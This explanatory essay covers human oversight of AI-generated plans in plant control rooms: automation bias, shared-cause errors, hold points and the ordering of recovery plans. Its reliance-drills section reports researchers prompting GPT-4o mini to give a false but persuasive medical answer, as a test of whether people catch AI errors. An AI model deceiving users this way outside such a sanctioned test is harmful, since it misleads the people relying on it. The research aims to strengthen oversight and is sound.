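Suppose nobody mentions the wet floor. The cooling loop is leaking, but the system recommends taking the level sensor out of service, and the operator agrees. The table continues this invented example, in which isolating the loop by hand takes 7 minutes and the coolant reaches the danger level after 15.

| Minutes since the leak began | In the plant | What the operator sees |
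|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coolant starts to escape | The level reading begins to fall |
| 2 | The tank is still well above the danger level | A low-level alarm and a plan to disconnect the sensor |
| 3 | The operator disconnects the sensor | The alarm stops |
| 8 | The last moment to start isolating the loop by hand | Normal flow and temperature |
| 12 | The pump begins to draw in gas | The flow reading wavers |
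| 15 | The coolant reaches the danger level | The temperature begins to rise |

The plan is plausible because level sensors do fail and, early in a leak, nothing on the screen contradicts it. The operator could settle the question by phoning someone to check for leaked fluid on the floor beside the pump, but has little reason to call when the plan already provides an explanation.

Carrying out the plan makes the mistake harder to see. Disconnecting the sensor stops the alarm, as the operator expected. When the flow wavers at minute 12, the operator may blame their recent change to the instruments. One of the language models in the simulated Cessna made a similar mistake when it treated a persistent fire warning as a light that needed a reset.

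The operator can reverse the step by reconnecting the sensor. Doing so before about minute 7 would still leave time to isolate the loop. After that, the equipment may overheat even if the operator reconnects the sensor, because too little time remains to isolate the loop. Other plans contain a step that can't be reversed, such as venting gas to the atmosphere.

### Reasonable reliance and automation bias

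Relying on the system is usually sensible. In the long-run example, about 96 percent of delivered plans are correct, and an operator who investigated each one as if it were wrong would waste time in most emergencies. Automation bias, by contrast, is a fault in how the operator reaches the decision. The operator does not look for contrary evidence, even when it is readily available and the possible harm is large.

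A plan might assume that a sensor has failed and that no coolant is leaking. An operator who accepts it without phoning a colleague to check the floor may well have shown automation bias, even if the assumption is correct. If the operator phones, hears that the floor is dry and then accepts the plan, that is not automation bias, even if coolant turns out to be leaking inside a wall.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance by results. A person is over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve more effectively on their own. An investigator can measure this by comparing people's decisions with and without the advice. However, the definition can count the results of a sensible habit as over-reliance. If the system is right 96 times out of 100 and the unaided operator is right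 80 times, following the system gives more correct decisions overall. But some of the system's four errors will be on problems that the operator would have solved alone, and following the system on each of those counts as over-reliance.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had it made omission errors, missing events that it failed to announce, and commission errors, following its recommendations when their training and other, fully valid instruments contradicted them. Students without the computer did better at monitoring. In the cooling loop, disconnecting the sensor is a commission error, while overlooking the wavering flow because the plan doesn't mention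 it would be an omission error.

Professionals can also accept incorrect plans. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave each of 30 airline pilots one of several versions of a tool for changing a flight's route. Depending on the version, the computer evaluated a route that the pilot had drawn, searched for a route within limits that the pilot had set, or proposed a route by itself. A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights.

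Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, note that designers cannot anticipate every situation and usually leave the final decision to a person as a safeguard. The experiments showed that a recommendation can weaken this safeguard if it appears early in the person's own evaluation, because it influences how they assess the situation as well as how they compare the alternatives. An operator who checks a plan after reading it may therefore be relying on an understanding of the plant that the plan has already influenced, so asking them to be more careful would not necessarily help.

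### A control-room study in which the AI group struggled

A more recent experiment in a simulated control room produced a result that looks like automation bias. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each participant worked alone, and each of the four groups of 23 had a different kind of support. The AI group had prioritized alarms, on-screen procedures, and software that detected the fault early, warned of its consequences and gave a short list of steps.

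In the hardest scenario, the cooling water for part of the plant failed and alarms flooded the screen. Participants could not repair the fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with it. Amazu and colleagues analyzed data from 87 participants and estimated each group's chance of success with a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on one another, and a logistic regression, which adds up their weighted effects.

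| Support | Medium scenario: network | Medium scenario: regression | Hardest scenario: network | Hardest scenario: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritized alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritized alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritized alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

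In the hardest scenario, the network estimates a 31 percent chance of success for the AI group, far below the 52 percent for people with paper procedures and prioritized alarms. But the regression ranks the AI group first. It has only one coefficient for the type of support, which suggests that it codes the groups as steps on a single scale. Such a model would be poor at detecting support that helped up to a point and then did harm. The network is more flexible, but the groups are small, and the gap between 52 and 31 percent is only four or five people in a group of 21. In a direct comparison, error rates did not differ significantly between the AI group and the group with on-screen procedures alone (p = 0.176).

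If the AI did make things worse, wrong advice is an unlikely explanation. According to *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), the software in this scenario first recommended that the operator switch a control to manual and change its target. That did not clear the fault, but the failure was part of the scenario, in which operators were expected to try this step before asking for help. The software then recommended calling the supervisor, and afterward it suggested cooling-water temperatures whenever the reactor strayed from its normal range.

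Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, measured how closely people in the AI group followed the recommended settings. People who strayed further from these settings took longer to recover the plant and recovered it less well. If the settings had been wrong, one would expect the opposite. This evidence isn't conclusive because Abbas and colleagues assumed that the settings were optimal, and people who were already struggling may have followed them less closely. They also report that participants found it difficult to follow the recommendations precisely during the alarm flood, so the more likely problem is that people couldn't make full use of good advice.

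The experiment did find signs that people with the AI gathered less information themselves. They did worse on questions the researchers asked about the plant during the scenarios, although they rated their own awareness about as highly as people without the AI did. In the easiest scenario, they opened fewer procedures, and eye tracking showed them looking at the AI's suggestion and the relevant control instead of the procedure. They also took their first control action after an average of 107 seconds, compared with 276 seconds without the AI. Going straight from the advice to the control saves time when the advice is right, but none of the three scenarios tested what would happen if it were wrong.

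### When one fault misleads everyone

An operator who looks for evidence can still accept an incorrect plan if the evidence contains the same error. At Milford Haven, for example, checking the misreported valve on the control-room screen would only have confirmed the mistake.

Other faults besides a false sensor reading can lead the software and the operator to the same mistake. The software can retrieve an out-of-date procedure that the operator also learned in training. Two sensors can fail together because the same technician miscalibrated both. In each case the operator's check looks like a second line of defense but isn't independent of the software.

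To see how much this matters, suppose that a share s of incorrect plans has a cause that also misleads the operator. If the operator catches a share d₁ of those plans and a share d₂ of the rest, the overall catch rate is

d = s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₂

Suppose s is 20 percent, d₁ is 15 percent and d₂ is 90 percent. These invented figures give the same overall catch rate as the long-run example.

| Incorrect plans | Number | Catch rate | Caught | Accepted |
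|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a shared cause | 20 | 15% | 3 | 17 |
| Without a shared cause | 80 | 90% | 72 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 75% | 75 | 25 |

Of every 100 incorrect plans, 20 have a shared cause, but these make up 17 of the 25 that the operator accepts. Training operators to read plans more carefully would mostly affect the other eight. Raising the catch rate for ordinary errors from 90 to 95 percent would prevent four acceptances per 100 incorrect plans. A separate level gauge that raised the catch rate for shared causes from 15 to 60 percent would prevent nine.

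A second person may help less than a manager expects. If two people each miss a quarter of incorrect plans and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 6 plans in 100. But if both use the same displays and catch each type of error at the rates in the table, the second person will catch about 2.5 of the 17 plans with a shared cause that the first person missed, and 7 of the other eight. About 15 incorrect plans in 100 will still get through, more than twice as many as if their mistakes were independent, and nearly all of them will have a shared cause.

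### How trust can cancel out a release check

The stricter release check described earlier cut the average loss in the long-run example from 0.63 to about 0.50 by blocking half of the incorrect plans, provided that the catch rate stayed at 0.75. That condition may not hold. With the check in place, only one delivered plan in 44 is incorrect, compared with one in 24 before. Operators have fewer reminders that the system can be wrong, and they know that something has already screened the plan. If greater trust lowers the catch rate to 0.50, the average loss becomes

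L = (0.1155 × 2) + 0.02 × [(0.50 × 1) + (0.50 × 50)] = 0.231 + 0.510 ≈ 0.74

This is more than the 0.63 the plant lost without the stricter check. The check reduces the loss only if operators catch more than about 61 percent of the incorrect plans that remain.

These figures leave out rejected correct plans, which can change whether the check appears to help. If only the operators' criterion has shifted, they also reject fewer correct plans, and with the previous section's figures the loss barely changes, from 0.81 before the check to about 0.78 after it. If the catch rate falls because operators have stopped looking at the evidence, rejections of correct plans may not fall, and the loss then rises to about 0.91. A plant that introduces a check therefore needs to know both how often its operators accept plans and whether they are still looking at the evidence.

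Even if operators stay just as careful, their catch rate falls when the check uses the same sensors as the planner, because the check then blocks only errors without a shared cause. Of the 4 incorrect plans in 100 events, 0.8 on average have a shared cause. If the check blocks 2 of the other 3.2, 2 incorrect plans remain, and the operator catches only 60 percent of them. The average loss is then about 0.64, no lower than it would be without the check.

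### Judging before seeing the advice

The flight-planning experiments strengthen the case for letting people assess the situation before they see a recommendation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) studied a related idea in two online experiments with 90 volunteers each. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe using a proposed trajectory. The AI adviser was always right about the trajectory in one experiment and right 60 percent of the time in the other.

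Some participants began by studying the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Others studied the same information and answered simple questions about it, such as which satellite was closest. A control group received none of this information. Participants then examined six charts of the trajectory and recorded their own decision before they saw the AI's. The background information improved the initial and final judgments of those who received it and helped them recognize the conditions in which the AI made mistakes.

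The result supports giving people the relevant facts, but it does not establish that the order matters. Everyone recorded a decision before seeing the AI's advice, so no group saw the advice first. The control group also never received the background information, rather than receiving it later. The evidence also comes from outside control work, from volunteers who needed no relevant experience and worked without a time limit or interruptions from alarms.

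In a control room, asking operators to enter a diagnosis first would add a little time to every plan. If the diagnosis conflicts with the plan, they have a reason to look further, but they may also defend their diagnosis when the plan is correct.

Having operators judge the situation before they see the plan does little about shared causes, which mislead both the operator and the software. An operator who looks only at a faulty sensor will form a wrong opinion even without seeing the plan. In the earlier table, even if judging first let operators catch every ordinary error, they would still accept 17 of the 100 incorrect plans.

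### Confirmation before an irreversible step

Independent confirmation is meant to address those 17 plans. Before taking an irreversible step, the operator gets evidence from an independent source. In the cooling loop, a colleague could read a glass gauge on the side of the tank, ideally without hearing the software's diagnosis or the operator's. A colleague who is asked, "Can you confirm that the sensor has failed?" may look for a broken sensor instead of a puddle from a leak.

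*NuHF Claw*, the nuclear control-room design, has something close to this. It estimates the operator's workload and the chance of human error as the event develops, and a "governance safety gate" requires human approval when the risk passes a set limit. But the gate does not ensure that the person approving the step has any new information. If they see the same screen as before, a shared cause can mislead them a second time. A wrong diagnosis might also make the estimated risk too low to trigger the gate.

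The argument for independent confirmation relies more on calculations about shared causes than on trials with operators. In the long-run example, about one in every 92 plans that the operator carries out is incorrect, and accepting such a plan leads to 49 more units of loss than catching it. If confirmation reveals the error in 70 percent of these cases, it prevents an average of about 0.37 units of loss per plan carried out, nearly a fifth of the loss from having no plan. As a rough guide, confirmation is worthwhile if the delay adds less loss than that.

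This usually rules out confirming every step. The operator can confirm only the steps that would be irreversible or very expensive to reverse, but there may not be time even for those. Suppose the colleague needs four minutes to reach the tank. If the operator asks at minute 2, the answer arrives at minute 6, two minutes before the operator must start isolating the loop, but if the operator asks at minute 5, it arrives too late.

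### Hold points

A hold point is a place in a plan where the operator stops, compares the plant's response with a prediction written in advance, and continues only if the two agree. Unlike the checks described so far, a hold point works after the operator has accepted the plan, so it can limit the damage from an incorrect plan that those checks missed.

The prediction has to be one that would probably be false if the plan were wrong. The procedure for a failed level sensor predicts normal flow and temperature. Suppose this is true over the first five minutes in 95 percent of sensor failures and 90 percent of leaks. The hold point then stops the incorrect plan in only 10 percent of leaks, and passing it may make the operator more confident in the plan. A better prediction would be "The glass gauge shows a steady level for two minutes." If this were true in 95 percent of sensor failures but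 only 20 percent of leaks, the hold point would stop the incorrect plan in 80 percent of leaks.

In the long-run example, the operator accepts an incorrect plan in one event out of 100, at a loss of 50 units. Suppose the better hold point stops 80 percent of these plans early enough to reduce the loss to 5 units, which saves 0.36 units per event. It also stops 5 percent of correct plans by mistake, at an assumed loss of 1 unit each, and delays every plan, at an assumed loss of 0.1 units each. These added losses total about 0.14 units per event, so the average loss falls from 0.63 to about 0.41. The hold point would stop being worthwhile if the loss from delay exceeded about 0.34 units per plan, as it might when a fault develops quickly.

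Software can make similar comparisons while a plan is under way. In the medium scenario of the formaldehyde experiment, the main nitrogen supply to a tank failed. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the software first diagnosed a failed control valve. Ten seconds later, it found that the actual nitrogen flow still differed from the expected flow and changed its diagnosis to a failure of the main supply. It then recommended switching to the backup supply and reducing the pump power while the backup started. The AI group had the highest estimated chance of success in this scenario under both statistical models, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of comparing the flows.

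The comparison worked because the nitrogen flow measurement was accurate. If an error in that measurement had caused the wrong diagnosis, comparing the prediction with the same measurement might have made the diagnosis look correct.

### Stopping a plan already begun

A plan also needs instructions for stopping. Without them, an operator may carry on after a prediction fails simply because the next step is on the screen. In the plan to disconnect the level sensor, the instructions are to reconnect the sensor and treat the event as a leak.

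The opposite plan is harder to stop. Suppose the operator has stopped the pump and closed the supply valve before learning that the loop is healthy and the sensor has failed. Leaving the plan half finished would be no safer than completing it, because the equipment already has no cooling. The operator has to reopen the valve and restart the pump, and the equipment may be hotter than the normal starting procedure allows. The plan should therefore show, before each step, whether the operator can reverse it, how long reversing it takes and what will have changed in the meantime.

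A hold point, like the end of a partial plan, should come where the plant can wait safely. In the isolation plan, this point is before the pump stops, so that the operator can check for a leak while cooling continues. If the leak is fast, the plant loses coolant it may need even during this pause.

The crew must also agree on who can stop a plan. A field operator who sees a dry floor should be able to interrupt the isolation without first proving that the sensor has failed. A short pause before the pump stops does less damage than an unnecessary loss of cooling.

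### Reliance drills

Incorrect plans are too rare for a plant's staff to estimate its catch rate from experience. With four serious events a year, a crew in the long-run example would receive an incorrect plan about once every six years, or once every 12 or 13 years with the stricter release check. Operators could lose much of their ability to catch errors without anyone finding out until an accident.

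Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills to fill this gap. An investigator deliberately puts mistakes into an AI system's advice and observes whether people notice and reject them. The investigator can edit the advice by hand or, if the system is a language model, instruct it to mislead the user. As a demonstration, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to give a false answer, with a short, convincing explanation, to a medical question that it normally answered correctly.

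These drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. Before a drill, the investigator chooses a mistake that is serious but not too obvious and assesses the risk. Afterward, the investigator checks whether the drill caused any real harm and explains the exercise to the people involved. Someone who misses a mistake may get a warning at first and a training course if they keep missing them. If many people miss the same mistakes, the organization should consider changing how it makes decisions or, in extreme cases, removing the AI.

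An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic kind, but a planted error could cause a real accident. Hunter and colleagues say that some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, are always too dangerous for such drills, which should then take place only in a dedicated training environment. The same caution makes sense in a live plant emergency. A simulator avoids the danger but is somewhat less realistic, because operators there expect trouble and may check plans more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift.

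Drills may also make staff anxious that someone could trick them at any moment. Staff may overcorrect and reject good advice, or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. To detect overcorrection, organizers should include correct plans as well as incorrect ones and record how often operators reject each kind.

The method is a proposal, and its main worked example is a doctor using AI to draft emails to patients. Hunter and colleagues offer no trial showing that drills reduce accidents in control rooms or elsewhere. Drills are also an imprecise test of individuals. An operator who catches 75 percent of errors in the long run would usually catch between 11 and 18 of 20 planted errors, and one who catches 50 percent would usually catch between 6 and 14, so a result of 12 could easily come from either. Pooling results across a crew would give a better estimate and may cause less anxiety than grading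 each person.

The kind of planted error matters as much as the number. A missing step in a written plan is easy to prepare, but it tests only the kind of mistake that the operator in the earlier table catches 90 percent of the time. To test for errors with a shared cause, the simulator has to give the software and the operator the same false reading and show the true level on a gauge that someone has to go and check.

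## Choosing which plan to put first

In the cooling-loop example, two plans fit the falling level reading, and the system has to put one ahead of the other. What happens in the plant depends on the order in which the operator tries them, which may differ from the order on the screen because an operator may start with the second plan listed. The steps within each plan also have an order, such as stopping the pump before closing the valves. Given the right inputs, a designer can use a short calculation to find the best order for trying the plans, but only experiments can show how a list affects the person reading it.

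### Probability and cost

Trying the most probable plan first takes the least effort on average if every plan takes the same effort to try and a wrong one does no harm. If some plans take more effort than others, a different order may take less overall.

Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994), in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, studied the order in which to repair the parts of a broken device. They applied their method to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines. With two possible repairs, the technician should start with the first if

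p₁/C₁ > p₂/C₂

where p is the chance that a repair fixes the device and C is what the repair costs. In their 1995 article, *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, one example has repairs that cost 10 and 20. Suppose the cheaper repair has a 40 percent chance of being the right one and the other has 60 percent. Starting with the cheaper repair then costs 22 on average (10 + 0.6 × 20), while starting with the more probable one costs 24 (20 + 0.4 × 10).

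Heckerman and colleagues credit Kalagnanam and Henrion with extending the rule to any number of repairs. Lín (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation*, traces the rule to work by Smith in 1956 and Bellman in 1957. The rule is popular because it is fast. It leaves out observations and needs only one ratio for each repair, whereas, according to Heckerman and colleagues, a full decision tree for a device with five components and three possible observations would have nearly 340,000 endpoints.

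### Adding the harm if wrong

A technician who replaces the wrong part of a printer loses time and money, but the printer is no worse off. An operator who isolates a healthy cooling loop leaves the equipment without cooling. A rule for control rooms therefore needs another term, h, for the harm that a plan does if it is wrong. If p is the plan's probability of being correct and c is its cost to try, the operator should start with the plan that has the largest value of

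p / (c + h)

The table applies this to the cooling loop, with invented values.

| Plan | Probability correct (p) | Cost to try (c) | Harm if wrong (h) | p / (c + h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the loop | 0.7 | 1 | 20 | 0.033 |
| Take the level sensor out of service | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.100 |

The two plans cost the same to try and a leak is more than twice as likely as a failed sensor, so the older rule would put isolation first. If isolation is correct, the operator loses 1 unit. If it is wrong, the operator loses 1 unit for trying it, 20 for the harm and 1 more for the sensor plan, or 22 in total. The average loss is

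(0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 22) = 7.3

If the operator starts with the sensor plan, a wrong first choice costs only 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 units, and the average loss is

(0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 4) = 3.1

The less probable plan should therefore go first.

The same reasoning works for a longer list. Take any two neighboring plans, A and B, and swap them. If the correct plan is earlier in the list, the operator never reaches A or B. If it is later, the operator tries both and suffers both losses in either order. The swap matters only when A or B is correct. If A is correct, trying B first adds an unnecessary loss of c_B + h_B. If B is correct, trying A first adds c_A + h_A. A should therefore come first if

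p_B(c_A + h_A) < p_A(c_B + h_B)

which is the same as

p_A / (c_A + h_A) > p_B / (c_B + h_B)

Any list that is not in descending order of this ratio has a neighboring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the average loss. Repeating these swaps eventually sorts the list, so descending order is best. The proof assumes that exactly one plan is correct, that the operator recognizes a wrong plan after trying it, and that the harms add up without changing the other plans.

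The extra term has to be a loss that occurs when the plan is wrong. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: A Framework for Repair and Experiment* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) describes a technician who inspects each component and repairs it only if it is faulty. The cost of inspection affects the best order, but the cost of repair does not, because the technician has to repair the faulty component whatever the order. A good order can avoid the harm from a wrong plan, so the ratio should include that harm.

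In this example, isolation should go first only if the probability of a leak is above 87.5 percent. Nobody will know that probability exactly, but a rough estimate is enough. The other inputs deserve more suspicion.

### When the sensor plan should not go first

The harm from wrongly disconnecting the sensor depends on how much coolant escapes before the operator finds out. A harm of 2 units corresponds to a slow leak. At 8 units, the two orders have the same average loss, and above that, isolation should go first. If a burst pipe raised the harm to 15 units, the average loss would be 12.2 starting with the sensor plan and 7.3 starting with isolation.

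The assumption that the operator recognizes a wrong plan is also doubtful for the cooling loop. In the earlier timeline, flow and temperature stayed normal for several minutes after the operator disconnected the sensor. Let u be the chance that, during a leak, the operator fails to notice that the sensor plan was wrong. If the total loss is then 50 units, as in the long-run example, the average loss for starting with the sensor plan is

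(0.3 × 1) + 0.7 × [(1 − u) × 4 + u × 50] = 3.1 + 32.2u

Starting with isolation still leads to a loss of 7.3, provided that the operator always recognizes a wrong isolation from the rising temperature. The sensor plan should therefore go first only if u is below about 13 percent. In the earlier hold-point example, flow and temperature still looked normal in 90 percent of leaks. Relying on those readings would give an average loss of about 32. The glass gauge missed only 20 percent of leaks, but relying on it would still give an average loss of 9.5, so the operator should isolate the loop first after all.

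A low figure for harm often depends on the assumption that someone will stop the plan in time. A designer who enters 2 units for the sensor plan should be able to name the observation that would show the plan is wrong, and say how soon it would appear.

Trying one plan can also change another. Disconnecting the sensor removes the reading the operator would use to check whether the isolation procedure has worked. They would have to reconnect the sensor before isolating the loop, or isolate it without that check.

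### Faults that break the assumptions

Power cuts show how several of these assumptions can fail together. Thiébaux, Cordier and colleagues (1996), in *Supply Restoration in Power Distribution Systems*, studied the network of the French utility Electricité de France (EDF). When a line has a permanent fault, a circuit breaker opens and cuts off part of the network. The operator then has a few minutes to locate the faulty area, isolate it and restore power to everyone else. Detectors along the line show where the fault might be, but they can break or give false readings. In one example, a set of conflicting readings has five possible explanations, even assuming there is only one fault.

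As in the cooling loop, different explanations can require incompatible plans. The operator may have to carry out part of a plan to find out which explanation is right, and even then the result can be ambiguous. If the breaker opens again during the restoration, the operator may have isolated the wrong area, there may be a second fault, or a switch may have failed to open even though its status showed it as open.

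Thiébaux and colleagues argue that software should ideally consider the risks of failure when it evaluates a plan. EDF's first prototype did not. A more general planner took some of these risks into account but could handle only toy networks. The researchers' own prototype assumes an exact state of the network when it plans, and changes the plan when observations contradict that assumption.

Lín shows that finding the best order becomes computationally hard when certain assumptions fail, such as when one fault can cause another (a coolant leak soaking the sensor's wiring, for example) or when one action can fix several faults. If one action can fix several faults but only one fault is present, the technician can recalculate the probabilities after each failed action and choose the remaining action with the highest ratio of probability to cost. This keeps the average cost to at most four times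 the lowest possible, but the guarantee does not cover harm that occurs only when an action is wrong.

Plans can also share preparatory work. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information*, a 2012 paper, deals with this problem in repairs, where several may require taking the same machine apart. In a plant, two plans might both require someone to walk to the same building. Suppose the walk takes 4 minutes, each plan then takes 1 minute to try, and each has a 30 percent chance of being correct. A third plan takes 5 minutes and has a 40 percent chance, and none of the three does harm if wrong. Separately, each of the first two has a ratio of probability to time of 0.3/5 = 0.06, below the third plan's 0.4/5 = 0.08. Together they have a ratio of 0.6/6 = 0.10, so the operator should try both before the third.

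### The order of steps within a plan

Some steps have a required order. To restore power on the EDF network, the operator opens the switches around the suspected area and then recloses the breaker. Reclosing it first would send power back into the fault, and the breaker would open again. Software that ranks steps by cost or harm must keep such steps in order.

When steps can be done in any order, the reversible ones should usually come first, because operators often find evidence against a plan while carrying it out. In a hypothetical plan with two steps, the operator can reverse switching to a standby pump but not venting gas. The plan is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and in half of those the operator finds out after the first step and stops. When the plan is wrong, switching pumps does 1 unit of harm and venting does 20. The average harm across all cases is 1.1 units if the operator switches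 pumps first and 2.05 if they vent first.

Breese and Heckerman describe a similar habit among expert troubleshooters. Someone who cannot print over a network might first switch the computer to print locally, see whether that works, switch it back and only then start repairs. If local printing works, the troubleshooter can rule out many possible faults in the computer with little effort.

A deadline can reverse this order. In the pump and gas example, switching pumps first saves 0.95 units on average. But if delaying the venting causes a loss of more than about 1 unit whenever venting is the correct plan, the operator should vent first.

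Deadlines also affect the order of whole plans. The cooling loop's operator has to start isolating it by minute 8. If both plans appear at minute 2, the operator has six minutes to try the sensor plan and find out whether it was right. If they appear at minute 6, the operator has only two minutes and should probably isolate the loop immediately. A holding action that slows the fault could leave enough time to try the sensor plan, which is easier to reverse.

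### How position affects choices

People often favor options near the top of a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies that found this effect in search results. It also reports that when people and AI agents chose among 48 songs in random order, a song's position affected the people more than the agents.

The same paper warns that even a small position bias could lead a group of AI agents to settle on whatever happened to be at the top early on. Similarly, an advisory system that ranked plans by how often operators had accepted them could keep a plan first mainly because it started there.

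Evidence from more difficult choices is less clear. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people chose the first of four options 38.2 percent of the time on one set of questions and 20.9 percent of the time on others. The paper interprets the higher figure as a modest position bias. However, the first option was always correct in that set, so people who knew the answer would also have chosen it more often. In the other sets, the options were in random order, and people chose the first one less often than the 25 percent expected by chance.

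None of these participants were operators choosing an emergency plan. Designers still have good reason to worry about position, because the ordering rule can put a plan first even when it is probably wrong. An operator who mistakes the top plan for the system's diagnosis will think that the level sensor has failed, even though the list is based on probabilities that make a leak more likely. The screen should explain the order with a message such as "Try this first because it does less harm if wrong. A leak is more likely." The sensor plan should go first only if the operator would notice signs of a leak, and without that explanation the operator may not watch for them.

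### One recommendation or several

Layton and colleagues ran an experiment with 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. In one case, the computer made a poor suggestion for a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with thunderstorms along the way. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together, although a western route was safer.

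| What the computer did | Pilots who chose the poor route |
|---|---|
| Evaluated routes that the pilot drew | 1 of 10 |
| Also searched for a route when the pilot asked | 3 of 10 |
| Also suggested a route automatically | 4 of 10 |

With only ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could be due to chance. How the pilots decided is more informative. Nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion also explored a different kind of route in detail, so they did not simply accept the suggestion. Several worked out the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and defaulted to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One of them said afterward that he would have preferred the western route.

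Suggestions also helped in another case, where the efficient route was north of a storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north. Of the ten who had to draw their own, four went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Some of them had not checked the winds. A designer who removed all suggestions to prevent overreliance would also lose this benefit.

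Layton and colleagues propose showing the best plan of each kind, such as the best route north of a storm and the best route south of it. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. For the cooling loop, the system would show one plan for a leak and one for a failed sensor, instead of three versions of the isolation plan. The researchers did not test the idea, and they warn that people may fixate on the options shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that an option is poor.

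A longer list also takes longer to read. If only one plan can still finish in time, reading a second may use up the minutes needed for the first. Showing two plans makes more sense when the causes are hard to tell apart and a wrong choice would do serious harm.

Software can also present evidence without recommending anything, which avoids the shift in criterion described earlier. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, an online experiment with 290 people, participants performed as well with evidence alone as with recommendations. Recommendations shifted experts' criterion as much as novices', so a plant should not count on experience to protect its operators from this shift.

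*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), on decision support for pilots, argues more broadly that a system which goes straight from data to a recommended result helps only with the last part of a decision, not with the thinking that leads up to it. The paper also notes that most of the proposed alternatives are still concepts, which makes it hard to judge whether they would work during an emergency.

### What ordering does for each failure

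If the release check tests draft plans one at a time, testing the most promising draft first makes it more likely that the operator sees a plan before the deadline. Changing the order doesn't help if none of the drafts would pass the check.

When the operator catches an incorrect plan, a second plan on the list gives them something to use next. The benefit is small in the long-run example, where halving the loss from a caught plan, from 1 unit to 0.5, lowers the average loss per event by only 0.015 units.

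There is more room for improvement in the loss from accepted incorrect plans. If putting less harmful plans first cut the loss from accepting an incorrect plan from 50 units to 25, the average loss would fall from 0.63 to 0.38. But the system would then sometimes put a less probable plan first, so the first plan would be wrong more often. If the share of events with an incorrect plan rose from 4 to 8 percent, the average loss would be 0.66 even with the 25-unit loss, slightly more than the original 0.63.

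No order helps if the correct plan is missing from the list. Suppose the cooling loop has been running at low power, and the coolant has cooled and contracted. The level really has fallen, but there is no leak and the sensor works. The operator should add coolant, which neither plan includes. Trying both plans leads to a loss of 24 units in either order, 3 from the sensor plan and 21 from isolation.

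Lín assumes that the available actions are sufficient to fix the fault, but admits that in real life people often buy a new device before they have tried everything. Heckerman and colleagues include a service call, which is expensive but certain to solve the problem. In a plant, a controlled shutdown could play this role.

Suppose the chance of a leak in the cooling loop is 63 percent, the chance of a failed sensor is 27 percent, and the chance that neither plan is correct is 10 percent. Let S be the loss from a controlled shutdown that is safe whatever the cause. Trying the sensor plan, then isolation, then a shutdown has an average loss of 5.19 + 0.1S, even if the operator recognizes every wrong plan. If S is below about 5.8 units, the operator should shut down immediately, so the list should include a controlled shutdown along with the two repair plans.

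## Gathering information safely before acting

An operator who works down an ordered list of plans may try wrong ones before finding the right one. It is often better to find out which plan is right before trying any. An information-gathering action is a step someone takes mainly to learn the state of the system, such as comparing two sensors.

### Observations that change the plan

In the cooling-loop example, the operator can't tell from the falling level reading whether there is a leak or a failed sensor. The pressure near the bottom of the tank depends on the height of the coolant above it, so the pressure should fall if there is a leak and stay steady if only the level sensor has failed. A single check of a pressure gauge can therefore distinguish the two situations, which call for opposite actions.

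Telling causes apart is useful only if they call for different plans. The repair crew will want to know whether coolant is escaping through a joint or a cracked weld, but the operator isolates the loop either way. Thiébaux and colleagues, in their study of the French power network, describe a 1992 method by Friedrich and Nejdl that sorts possible faults into clusters. Within a cluster, carrying out one merged plan costs less than finding out which fault is present, so the software only has to tell the clusters apart. The method needs reliable observations and plans that can be merged. The two plans for the cooling loop can't be merged, because one stops the pump and the other keeps it running.

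A test also has to come before any step that destroys the evidence. In *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering*, Draper, Hanks and Weld (1994) describe a robot that must paint a part, then ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed. Three parts in ten are flawed, and every flawed part starts with a visible blemish. The robot's inspection detects a blemish 90 percent of the time and never reports one that isn't there. A planner that can't make later steps depend on the inspection has to assume the part is sound, so it succeeds at best 70 percent of the time. Inspecting before painting and acting on the result raises this to 97 percent. Inspecting after painting reveals nothing about the flaw, because paint covers the blemish without repairing the part.

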